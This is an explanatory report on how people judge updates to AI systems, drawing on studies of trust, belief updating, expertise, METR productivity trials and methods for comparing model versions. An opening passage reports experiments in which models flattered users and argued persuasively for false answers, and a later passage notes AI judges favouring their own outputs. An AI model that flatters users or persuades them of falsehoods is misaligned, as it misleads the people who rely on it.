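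Flattery early in a conversation was also associated with greater success in persuading people, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, an update that made a system more flattering could lead users to rely on it more without changing its accuracy.

People may be more cautious in ordinary use than they were in these experiments. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, and the models had instructions to argue for false answers as persuasively as they could. Each person had only five short conversations, and most participants in the first three experiments were students in their early twenties. Someone who acts on bad financial advice has more reason to reconsider its source, although the loss may come months later and have several possible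 causes.

### Beliefs that don't move, and behaviour that doesn't follow

Even when people do find out whether a system was right, the information may not change how they use it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, distinguish three ways this can go wrong:

- The person's stated belief about the system's accuracy does not change.
- The belief changes in the right direction, but too little.
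- The belief changes, but the person goes on relying on the system as before.

They reanalysed data from their earlier paper, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which 240 American adults each did 30 tasks with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. For each task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. The AI's accuracy on each kind of task stayed the same throughout, so this experiment did not include an update either.

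The researchers compared the estimates with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's starting belief, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since, and S is the number of earlier cases the starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 80% with S = 10 and sees one wrong answer should drop to 8/11, or about 73%. If they see one right answer instead, they should rise to 9/11, or about 82%.

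| Failure | What the data show |
|---|---|
| The belief does not move | 67.3% of estimates stayed exactly the same; another 9.1% moved by less than 5 points |
| The belief moves too little | On average, estimates moved about 0.49 times as far as the rule required; those that moved at all, about 0.95 times |
| The belief moves, but behaviour does not | Not counted |

Many of the cases in the 67.3% were hardly failures. A person who expects a right answer and gets one has little to learn from it, and may not bother to move a slider from 80 to 82. People were more likely to change their estimates when the result was further from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues also point out that people round their answers or get tired of giving them, so they may leave an estimate unchanged even when their belief has shifted.

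Some people failed to use information that would have helped them. Participants who never changed an estimate in 30 trials were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. The others began about as far off, at 30.5 points, but finished at 21.1. Both groups had seen equally surprising results, so the first group had as much reason to reconsider.

The average of 0.49 describes few individual decisions well. Someone who always moves half as far as they should has about that average, but so does someone who moves the full distance half the time and otherwise ignores the evidence. The first person needs more evidence, while the second needs a prompt to consider it, such as a running total of the system's errors. The figure of 0.95 suggests that the second pattern is common, but it is probably too high because it excludes every trial on which people did not respond.

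Users also carry their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one kind of task to another. In the earlier analysis, people who finished one kind of task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two was unrelated. An update that improves an AI at one kind of task could therefore raise users' trust in it on others.

#### Low opinions and high reliance

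Biswas and colleagues did not count the third failure, but their earlier analysis found that people with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy were more likely to let it answer. These people's behaviour therefore followed their beliefs to some extent. The same was true of those in the gridworld experiment's salient-contrast group who left the last game to better agents.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that people can rate an adviser poorly and still follow it. In the second experiment, people who never learned the correct answers rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet adopted its final answer just as often. In the first, people rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, though 61% had just followed it. They gave these ratings after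 the last question, so some may have formed their low opinion too late to act on it.

People who got no feedback also resisted some false claims without becoming warier of the adviser. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions of the third experiment, it persuaded 81% if it argued for the truth and 48% if it argued for a falsehood. But those who had heard only falsehoods were no less likely to believe the adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. A chatbot user might reject several bad answers from a new version and still accept the next one as readily as before.

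### When an update changes the explanations

Some systems explain their recommendations, for example by showing which facts about a borrower mattered most. An update can change these explanations even when the recommendations stay the same. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested whether such changes affect how people use a system.

In one experiment, participants did a decision task in two phases, with a staged update to the AI between them. Everyone saw the same model and explanations in the first phase. In the second, the explanations changed more for some groups than for others. The recommendations in each phase were the same for every group, so only the explanations could cause differences between groups.

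One experiment asked people whether mushrooms were poisonous, which most of them knew little about. The other asked whether borrowers would fail to repay loans, a subject on which they had some common knowledge. In one part of the loan experiment, greater changes brought the explanations closer to what people already believed about borrowers, and in the other part, greater changes moved the explanations further from those beliefs.

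People noticed the changes in both experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people followed the recommendations. But in the loan task, trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations fitted people's prior knowledge better and fell when they fitted it worse, partly because people believed the model's accuracy had changed.

It was reasonable for users to follow the advice as often as before, since the explanations had changed but the advice had not. Their change in trust is harder to justify, though a new explanation can be a good reason to worry about future cases. If a loan model starts to rely on something irrelevant, its recommendations may soon get worse even if today's are the same. Wang and Yin used simple explanations with obvious differences, so users might not notice smaller changes in a longer explanation.

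Users trusted the new model less but did not change how they used it, so a developer who asked only about trust might have concluded that their use had changed too. Their decisions alone would not have revealed the loss of trust, which might later lead them to stop using the system.

### What a change notice can do

Guidelines for designing AI systems recommend telling users when a model's abilities change, ideally after thorough testing. Mohanty and colleagues point out that such testing can be impractical when people use a system for specialised work.

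No published experiment seems to have given release notes to some users of an updated system, withheld them from others, and compared how well the two groups relied on it. There is a little evidence from an actual update to Claude Code. Most users kept the lower default effort setting in spring 2026 even though a message had explained it, so a notice doesn't guarantee that people will change how they use a product.

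A notice could make reliance worse. Wang and Yin cite research in which people who knew little about machine learning expected a model to correct its own errors and improve over time. Such people may take "updated" to mean they can check less. The table uses the insurance office example again, where the new version makes four errors on handwritten forms and eight on typed ones. The staff's reactions are guesses, and the last row assumes that all eight typed errors are on ten forms with foreign addresses.

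| Notice | Forms the staff check | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| None | The 20 handwritten ones | 8 |
| "Accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%" | Half of the handwritten ones | About 10 |
| "The system has changed, so check everything for now" | All 100 | 0 |
| "Typed forms with foreign addresses may now contain errors" | The 20 handwritten ones and the 10 with foreign addresses | 0 |

The notice about accuracy is true but leads to the worst result. A general warning works if staff check every form, but few offices would do so for long, and a company that updates its system every few weeks could not keep asking them to. The last notice is the most useful because it describes where the new errors are.

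A company can write a notice like that if it has run both versions on the same cases and knows the right answers. It needs the same information to calculate a compatibility score. It could group the cases that only the old version got right and describe what they have in common. This will be harder for a general chatbot, because its new errors may have little in common. Sheng and Lu found no universal signal that predicts which correct answers will become wrong after an update.

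A specific notice can also help users decide how much weight to give their old experience. Suppose a user saw the old version answer 80 of 100 contract questions correctly, and the new version then answers five of the next ten correctly. If they count all their old experience, the learning rule gives a belief of (80 + 5) / (100 + 10), or 77%. If they learned from a notice that the system now handles contracts differently, they might count that experience as only ten cases, eight of them correct. The rule then gives (8 + 5) / (10 + 10), or 65%. For work that the update did not affect, they should keep counting all their old experience.

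## What expertise adds

Some users may recognise a bad update without any notice from the company. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose, a software engineer may guess that a new system prompt has made the answers shorter, and someone who has used the same coding assistant daily for a year may notice that it no longer reads files before editing them. Each kind of expertise could help with a different part of the judgment.

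| Kind of expertise | What it could help a user see | What the user still could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | Whether a particular answer is right | How the system does on cases the user never tries |
| Knowing how AI systems work | Which failures are likely, and how little one good answer proves | Whether an answer on an unfamiliar subject is right |
| Long use of one system | Departures from its usual behaviour | Whether the new behaviour is better |

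Subject knowledge has the best evidence behind it, though most of that evidence comes from one experiment, which did not involve a language model.

### Experts and novices with an insect classifier

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared people who had studied entomology with people who had little or no knowledge of it. They analysed the answers of 111 people, who each looked at 40 photos of insects, spiders and similar creatures. Each photo came with a name supposedly chosen by an AI system, and a copy of the photo with the most telling parts highlighted. An entomologist on the research team had actually prepared the names and highlights. Of the 40 names, 19 were right.

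Everyone saw the same photos, but some people saw all the right names first and others all the wrong ones. After every five photos, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted to study first impressions, but the two orders also resemble extreme updates, in which a perfect system starts to get everything wrong or the reverse.

Novices hardly reacted to either change. The order made no significant difference to their average trust or to how it changed, and they overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders. In a final questionnaire, they reported far more trust in the system than the experts did. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen novice would report more trust than a randomly chosen expert about 90% of the time.

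The experts' trust depended heavily on what they saw first. Those who first saw correct names started with high trust, but it then fell significantly more than in any other group, and 21 of these 28 people described the fall in their comments. Those who first saw wrong names distrusted the system early, and their trust rose only a little, although the last 19 names were all correct. Only eight of these 27 people said their trust had increased, while five said it had decreased and 11 expressed strong distrust whatever the system did later.

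Under the formula for approval, a mistake lowers people's approval only if they recognise it, which may explain why novices missed the decline. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. In 50 answers from each version, an expert who recognises 90% of mistakes will find 9 with the old version and 18 with the new one. A novice who recognises 10% will find one with the old version and two with the new one, and could reasonably attribute the extra mistake to chance.

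Recognising mistakes doesn't explain why the experts were so slow to forgive. One of them noticed that the system had become much more accurate towards the end but still didn't trust it, writing that its earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". A system that is right half the time would give 19 right answers in a row about once in 500,000 attempts, so experts who recognised all 19 had strong evidence that something had changed. But the researchers had not told them that the system might change, and 21 mistakes in a row are a good reason for suspicion. Experts who have given up on an old version may likewise be slow to trust a much better one.

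Lay people in the face-detection experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues showed nearly the opposite pattern. They found an improvement easier to see than a decline. The two results need not conflict, because the studies differed in several ways. In the face-detection experiment, all the participants could recognise the mistakes, accuracy moved by only 20 points, and participants rated how much the system had changed instead of how much they trusted it.

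The experiment's "experts" included students with as little as a year of university courses in entomology, so real specialists might have done better. All participants saw sensible highlights even when the name was wrong, which may have made the mistakes more convincing to novices. This can't be checked because no group saw the names without highlights. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might behave like experts in a task where they can recognise mistakes.

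The researchers propose showing experts examples of both right and wrong results when they start to use a system, to prevent misleading first impressions. Companies could do the same when they release an update, since an expert who happens to see several failures on the first day may not give the new version another chance.

### Expert judgment of language models

In the most useful follow-up, experts and lay people would rate answers from two versions of a language model in a field such as medicine or law, and researchers would count the faults that only the experts caught. No such experiment seems to exist. The insect study is a weak substitute because every name was either right or wrong, whereas legal advice can be partly wrong or omit a point that only some lawyers consider essential. Researchers would therefore have to measure how often experts agree with one another. Otherwise, they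 could not tell whether experts and lay people differed because lay people knew less or because the right answer was uncertain.

Skill in a subject also helps only if people have the time and means to apply it. The student programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues knew the programming language and could run their own tests, but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. Expert testers sensed that something was off about the April 2025 version of GPT-4o but could not say what.

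People who think they are experts may also make the opposite mistake and trust an AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people. Those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. If an update improved the AI, such people would probably keep changing answers that were already right.

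### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Subject experts can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial tested how well people judge the benefit of a tool rather than an update, but the two judgments are similar because people see how long a task took with the tool or new version and have to imagine how long it would have taken otherwise.

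The 16 programmers worked on large software projects whose code is public, and had contributed to their project for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the programmers could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced. The table gives the results in minutes for a task that would take an hour without AI.

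| Who estimated or measured it | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 37 minutes |
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 37 minutes |
| The programmers, forecast | 46 minutes |
| The programmers, estimate after the trial | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

Allowing programmers to use AI made their tasks take 19% longer, but afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. They had originally forecast a 24% reduction, and months of experience barely changed their estimate.

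The measured times came from the programmers' own records of each task, so their mistake was in their overall impression. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which they couldn't observe in any single task because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. Anyone who switches to a new version of a system and never runs the old one again has the same problem.

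Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

Neither machine learning expertise nor experience with Cursor seemed to help much. The machine learning experts, who had a detailed description of the trial but did not take part in it, were less accurate than the programmers and no better than the economists. Programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the rest, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With 16 people, however, comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive.

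The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, and it may be specific to this setting. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. An expert, like the bookkeeper who gets more answers right than the system, may have less to gain from an AI than a beginner. Expertise therefore affects both how much an update helps a user and how well the user can judge it.

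#### METR's later findings

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original programmers took about 18% less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

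METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some of the keenest users stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

So the belief that AI saved time may have become true between the two trials. For the original programmers, the later estimate of 18% is close to the 20% they wrongly believed in 2025. People who always expect a tool to help will eventually be right if it keeps improving, even if they cannot tell when it helps.

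Programmers may have some sense of where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The same missing tasks and people weaken both estimates.

### Whether AI literacy makes people better judges

AI literacy means understanding what AI systems can do, how they work and how to evaluate their output. There is slight evidence so far that people who rate their own AI literacy highly judge their results less carefully, although this knowledge might be expected to make them more careful.

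Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools, with ChatGPT beside them on the screen. On average they got about 13 right but believed they had got 16.5. After the test, they also overestimated ChatGPT, thinking it would have got 17 or 18 right alone, when its actual average was 13.65. Nobody had shown them the correct answers, so they did not learn how reliable ChatGPT was from answering 20 questions with it.

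Participants then rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding did not score higher, but they overestimated their scores slightly more (the correlation was 0.21, and 0.20 among the 245 people who used ChatGPT in a second experiment). In the first experiment, someone whose claimed understanding was one standard deviation above average would overestimate their score by about 0.8 questions more than the average person. In the second experiment, people who claimed more understanding were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as measured by their confidence in each, but there was no significant link in the first.

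These correlations do not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. People who rate their knowledge generously may rate their test scores generously too, whether or not they use AI. The group that worked without ChatGPT in the second experiment could have been used to test this, but its members did not complete the AI literacy questionnaire.

People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, and people who worked alone overestimated theirs by 3.9, so it is doubtful that AI itself inflates people's estimates. Koch concludes from these and other studies that AI can improve people's work while making their self-assessment less accurate. The second experiment clearly supports only the claim that AI can improve people's work.

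Teaching people how to question an AI may work better than relying on what they say they know. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they used the model nor how well they did, and the workshop barely changed those ratings. To find good judges of an update, a company should therefore test candidates on answers with known mistakes instead of asking how much they know about AI.

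In the insect experiment, most of the novices were studying computing subjects, but they still trusted a system that was wrong more than half the time. Their studies apparently did not make up for being unable to tell butterflies apart, although studying computing is not the same as understanding AI.

### Long use of one system

Even the regular users in a diary study by Mohanty and colleagues disagreed about how two face-recognition models differed, though long experience ought to help people notice a change by giving them more to compare with. The researchers had expected participants to detect the switch between models partly because users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika had discussed apparent changes online.

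Experienced users report larger benefits from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. People who used AI more or had used it for longer gave higher estimates of value. They may have learned to get more out of it, or those who believed most in its benefits may have kept using it. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not measure anyone's output. METR examined the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

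METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, in which programmers badly misjudged their speed, and METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with their work. If METR's preferred explanation is right, seeing evidence of how people misjudge a tool may improve users' judgment more than further months of using it.

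Experience with an old version can also be a handicap, as it was for the players whose adviser began to fail on new kinds of objects. Researchers could test whether experience helps people notice changes by switching models without telling them, for both newcomers and people with months of daily use, and comparing the two groups' hits and false alarms.

### How far experts might do better with updates

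The main experiments on updates used lay participants. Mohanty and colleagues recruited people for the switching experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Solomon and colleagues taught participants the gridworld game with a short tutorial, a quiz and three practice rounds. These experiments may therefore underestimate how well a radiologist or a tax lawyer would judge an update to a system used in their own field.

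Subject knowledge would probably help most where lay people cannot recognise a wrong answer. It would help less in a task like the gridworld game, where everyone already knew the scoring rule. Many people still accepted harmful updates in that game after seeing only the board they had corrected. An expert who checks a new version on one or two familiar cases could likewise approve a bad update, even after judging every answer correctly.

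## Testing an update on your own work

Running both versions on a larger set of real work is a better test than trying one or two familiar cases. An individual or small team can do this with a spreadsheet, but few seem to.

### How people test now

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people who used AI every day. Most (82%) had "vibe-tested" a model, meaning they tried it on their own prompts and judged the results informally. Of the volunteers, 74% tried tasks from their own work and 65% compared the outputs of different models. But only 39% reran a prompt to see whether the answer was stable, and only 10% had a consistent set of prompts, while 51% improvised. Less technical users are probably even less systematic.

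Professionals often start the same way. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 12 of them began with "vibe checks". Eleven had tried to make their checks reusable, but most were not yet satisfied with the result. One designer of a writing assistant ran the same prompts for several fictional characters and scored each result out of ten in a large spreadsheet, so she could compare prompts on equal terms even though her scores were subjective.

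People test more when they have the right tools. A developer quoted in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) tried a prompt on three or four examples by hand, but on 50 to 100 with a proper set-up. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) introduces a tool that keeps each failure a user finds as a permanent test case and suggests similar ones. In a 16-person study, participants built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions with this tool than with a simpler one, and their edits changed the model's behaviour more consistently.

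People often read too much into small tests. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023) that people without AI expertise tended to overgeneralise from single successes and failures when they revised a chatbot's prompt. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warned that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, and that a model that fails at a task may do it correctly after the request is slightly reworded.

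### Why a handful of trials misleads

Suppose a new version has a 60% chance of winning each comparison against the old one, with no ties. After ten comparisons, it will have fewer wins than the old version about 17% of the time and the same number about 20% of the time. A user who picks the version with more wins will therefore miss the improvement more than a third of the time.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how often the test should indicate a difference where none exists (5% of the time, counting errors in both directions) and how often it should detect a real one (80% of the time, called 80% power).

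1. If the versions are equally good, the new one's share of wins in *n* comparisons varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. It strays more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5 only 5% of the time, so the cut-off for calling the new version better is 0.5 + 0.98/√n.
2. If the new version's true win rate is *p*, its share varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1-p)/n). To pass the cut-off 80% of the time, *p* must be 0.842 of these standard deviations above it.
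3. Putting the two together and solving for *n* gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1-p))) / (p - 0.5)]²

| True win rate of the new version | Behind after ten comparisons | Level after ten | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 23% | 783 |
| 60% | 17% | 20% | 194 |
| 70% | 5% | 10% | 47 |

Halving the new version's advantage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Few small teams will do 783 comparisons, so they should expect to detect only large differences. Missing a small difference usually matters little, unless the new version makes serious mistakes.

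Fixing the number of comparisons in advance is also important. If the two versions are equally good, someone who checks the result five times along the way and stops as soon as it looks significant has about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that they differ, instead of 5%.

### The procedure

| Step | Choice to make | Reason | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what "better" means | Which qualities count, and what result would lead you to adopt or reject the update | Reading the answers can change your standards | You want to change the rules once you know who is ahead |
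| 2. Collect real cases | How many, and from which kinds of work | Only cases the old version handled well can reveal new errors | Most of the cases are old failures |
| 3. Run both versions more than once | How many runs, with which prompts and settings | Answers vary even when the system has not changed | Two runs of the old version differ as much as the old and new versions do |
| 4. Hide the versions and shuffle their order | Who, or what program, holds the key | People may expect the new version to be better | You can tell the versions apart by their style |
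| 5. Judge the answers | Which cases have a right answer, and which depend on preference | A wrong answer can be pleasant to read | You pass an answer without looking anything up |
| 6. Count wins, losses and newly broken cases | How to group the cases | An average can hide a regression | You have a single overall score |
| 7. Adopt, reject or keep both | How much each kind of error costs | Some errors do far more harm than others | Your decision ignores the rule from step 1 |
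| 8. Rerun the set later | How often, and which cases to add | The system may change again without notice | Scores rise while your everyday results get worse |

The effort should depend on the possible harm. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". Someone who uses a chatbot for birthday messages can skip all eight steps.

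### Choosing and running the cases

People tend to save the cases that annoyed them, but a test set of old failures is biased in favour of any update. Suppose a system answers any given question correctly 80% of the time, at random, and you collect 20 questions it got wrong. If you ask the same system those questions again, it will get about 16 right. Such a set also can't reveal a regression, because the old version already failed every case in it. Drawing cases at random from a month or two of ordinary work avoids both problems. Cases on which the versions differ most, like those in a salient-contrast demonstration, can help you see what changed, but including them would distort the count.

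The set should also cover every kind of work that matters. Anthropic's first tests missed the harm done by the length limit in Claude Code, but a broader set revealed it.

Testing an update with other people's prompts may mislead you about whether it is better for your own work. Itzhak and colleagues had a model rewrite standard programming tasks to suit four invented users, and other models then judged the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o on 9% of the original tasks but on 94% of the rewritten ones. When the tasks were reworded neutrally, the figure was 8%. The size of this reversal is uncertain, because the rewritten prompts also asked for longer explanations and a small check with human judges was inconclusive. Still, the result is a good reason to test an update with your own requests, in your own words.

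Both versions should get the same prompts, files and settings, each in a new conversation with memory switched off. However, people adjust their prompts to suit the version they have. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) points out that the best prompt can change when the model does, so an old prompt may put a new version at a disadvantage. If the new version does worse, it is worth revising the prompt and testing again on cases you did not use for the revision.

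Chatbot users often can't run the old version after an update, so they should save its answers beforehand. A set of prompts with dated answers is useful even if nobody looks at it until something seems wrong.

Running each case several times reduces the effect of chance, but it can't replace adding more cases. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Tripling the number of questions would have had about the same effect, because the smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Two or three runs of each case are a reasonable compromise when real cases are hard to find.

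### Judging the answers fairly

Writing the criteria down first is hard because people discover what they want by reading answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed developers changing their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, and called this "criteria drift". A new version can cause more drift by making mistakes that the criteria didn't anticipate. Someone who grades the old version first and gets stricter halfway through will be unfair to the new one. The researchers suggest reassessing earlier outputs after the criteria change. Grading a few practice cases beforehand should also settle most of the rules, and judging both versions' answers to each case together makes any remaining drift affect both equally.

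Users should first check answers that can be verified, such as dates and totals, against their records. They can then use their preference to choose between two correct answers and to judge matters such as tone.

#### Position and length

A judge has position bias if the order of two answers affects the choice. People seem to have little of it when they compare chatbot answers. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. But that is an average over many people, and one tired person could still favour whichever answer comes first. Shuffling the order of the answers is easy and prevents this habit from helping one version.

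Length is harder to deal with because shuffling the answers doesn't remove its effect. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges, people preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. A longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. But updates often change answer length, as fine-tuning did in the study by Kirk and colleagues. A simple check is to tally results separately for pairs whose lengths differ by less than a quarter. If the new version wins only when its answer is much longer, the person judging has to decide whether the extra text was worth reading.

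Length and layout can also reveal which version wrote an answer. To test for this, the judge can guess the version for each pair before seeing the key. A judge who guesses right in 50 of 60 pairs was not judging blind, and their preferences may partly reflect what they expected of the update. Removing headings and bullet points from both answers helps hide the version, and is suitable if layout isn't being judged.

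### AI models as judges

An AI judge can spare a small team from reading hundreds of answers, but the team has to allow for its biases.

Position bias varies between judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose between two summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of the most consistent model's verdicts and 53% of the least consistent model's. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found much less position bias in five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For these models, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than asking again without swapping them, compared with 37 and 21 more for two models from 2024.

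Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These cost a thirty-seventh as much as the newer language models, which makes them attractive to a small team, but all eight had position bias. In most tests, irrelevant cues mainly changed verdicts the models had been unsure of. This matters for updates because two versions of one system often give similar answers, so many comparisons are close. The usual remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if the same version wins both times.

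Style affects even the newest judges' choices. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models. The effect of length varies between judges. Most of the 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer more often than people did, and the gap reached 9 points for overall quality when one answer was at least twice as long, but the five newer models in the other study marked down padded answers. An update that changes only the tone or length of answers could therefore seem better or worse depending on which judge a team picks.

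The most serious weakness is that AI judges may miss errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked one another's feedback on faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. A judge like this makes versions look more alike than they are. If it accepts a share *s* of right answers and catches a share *c* of wrong ones, then

measured difference = (s + c - 1) × true difference

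If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers (s = 0.96) and catches 25% of wrong ones (c = 0.25), the apparent gain in accuracy is s + c − 1, or 0.21, times the real gain. An update that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% would therefore seem to raise it from about 90% to 92%. Newer models may well catch more errors when used as judges, but the formula applies to any judge whose s and c are the same for both versions.

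A high rate of agreement with people does not rule this problem out. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had models check a set of paired sentences, about 5.5% of which were faulty. The models agreed with most human judges on 94% to 95% of the pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, while a single person found 47%. Approving every pair would have given about the same agreement. For a better check, you could take 20 right answers, change a figure or a name in each, and count how many of these errors the judge catches.

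Three further precautions are cheap:

- Don't let either version judge itself. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points, though another model slightly disfavoured its own.
- Keep the judge the same from one test to the next. Otherwise a change in the scores may come from the judge.
- Don't rely on a panel of models to correct one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting added little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

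### Why to use the same cases for both versions

Suppose the old version is right 80% of the time and the new one 85%. If each version gets its own separate sample of cases, the number needed per version is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1-m)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1-p₁) + p₂(1-p₂))]² / (p₂ - p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and *m* is their average. With 0.80 and 0.85, this comes to 906 cases for each version, or 1,812 in all. Much of that effort goes into averaging out luck, since one version may simply have received easier cases.

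Giving both versions the same cases removes that source of luck. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If *q* is the share of cases on which exactly one version is right, and *d* is the difference in accuracy, then

n = [1.96 × √q + 0.842 × √(q - d²)]² / d²

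| Cases that only the new version gets right | Cases that only the old version gets right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | 909 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 |
| 6% | 1% | 218 |

All three rows describe a rise from 80% to 85%. In the first, the two versions' errors are unrelated, so using the same cases only avoids collecting a second set. Successive versions of a system usually fail on many of the same cases, which reduces the number of cases needed further. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models and found that using the same cases reduced the number needed by a factor of 2.15 in the median pair, and by 1.3 to 5.4 across all pairs.

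Even so, small test sets can miss real differences. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on 45 scenarios, calculates that with 10 disagreements it could reliably detect only a difference of 18.5 points or more.

### An example with 60 cases

Consider a hypothetical firm of two bookkeepers that uses an assistant to draft replies to clients. A new version has arrived, and the old one is still available. The bookkeepers agree on three rules before they look at any answers:

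- A draft is right if every amount, date and tax rule in it is correct.
- They will adopt the new version if it fixes more cases than it breaks.
- If any kind of email loses more than two cases overall, they will test that kind further before deciding.

The two bookkeepers draw 60 emails at random from the past three months and run each version three times on every email. One bookkeeper removes the version labels and shuffles the drafts, and the other checks them against the firm's records and the official tax guidance. A version passes on an email if at least two of its three drafts are right.

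| Kind of email | Cases | Old version right | New version right | Newly fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice queries | 20 | 13 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Payment reminders | 16 | 11 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Expense claims | 14 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| VAT questions | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 48 | 12 | 6 |

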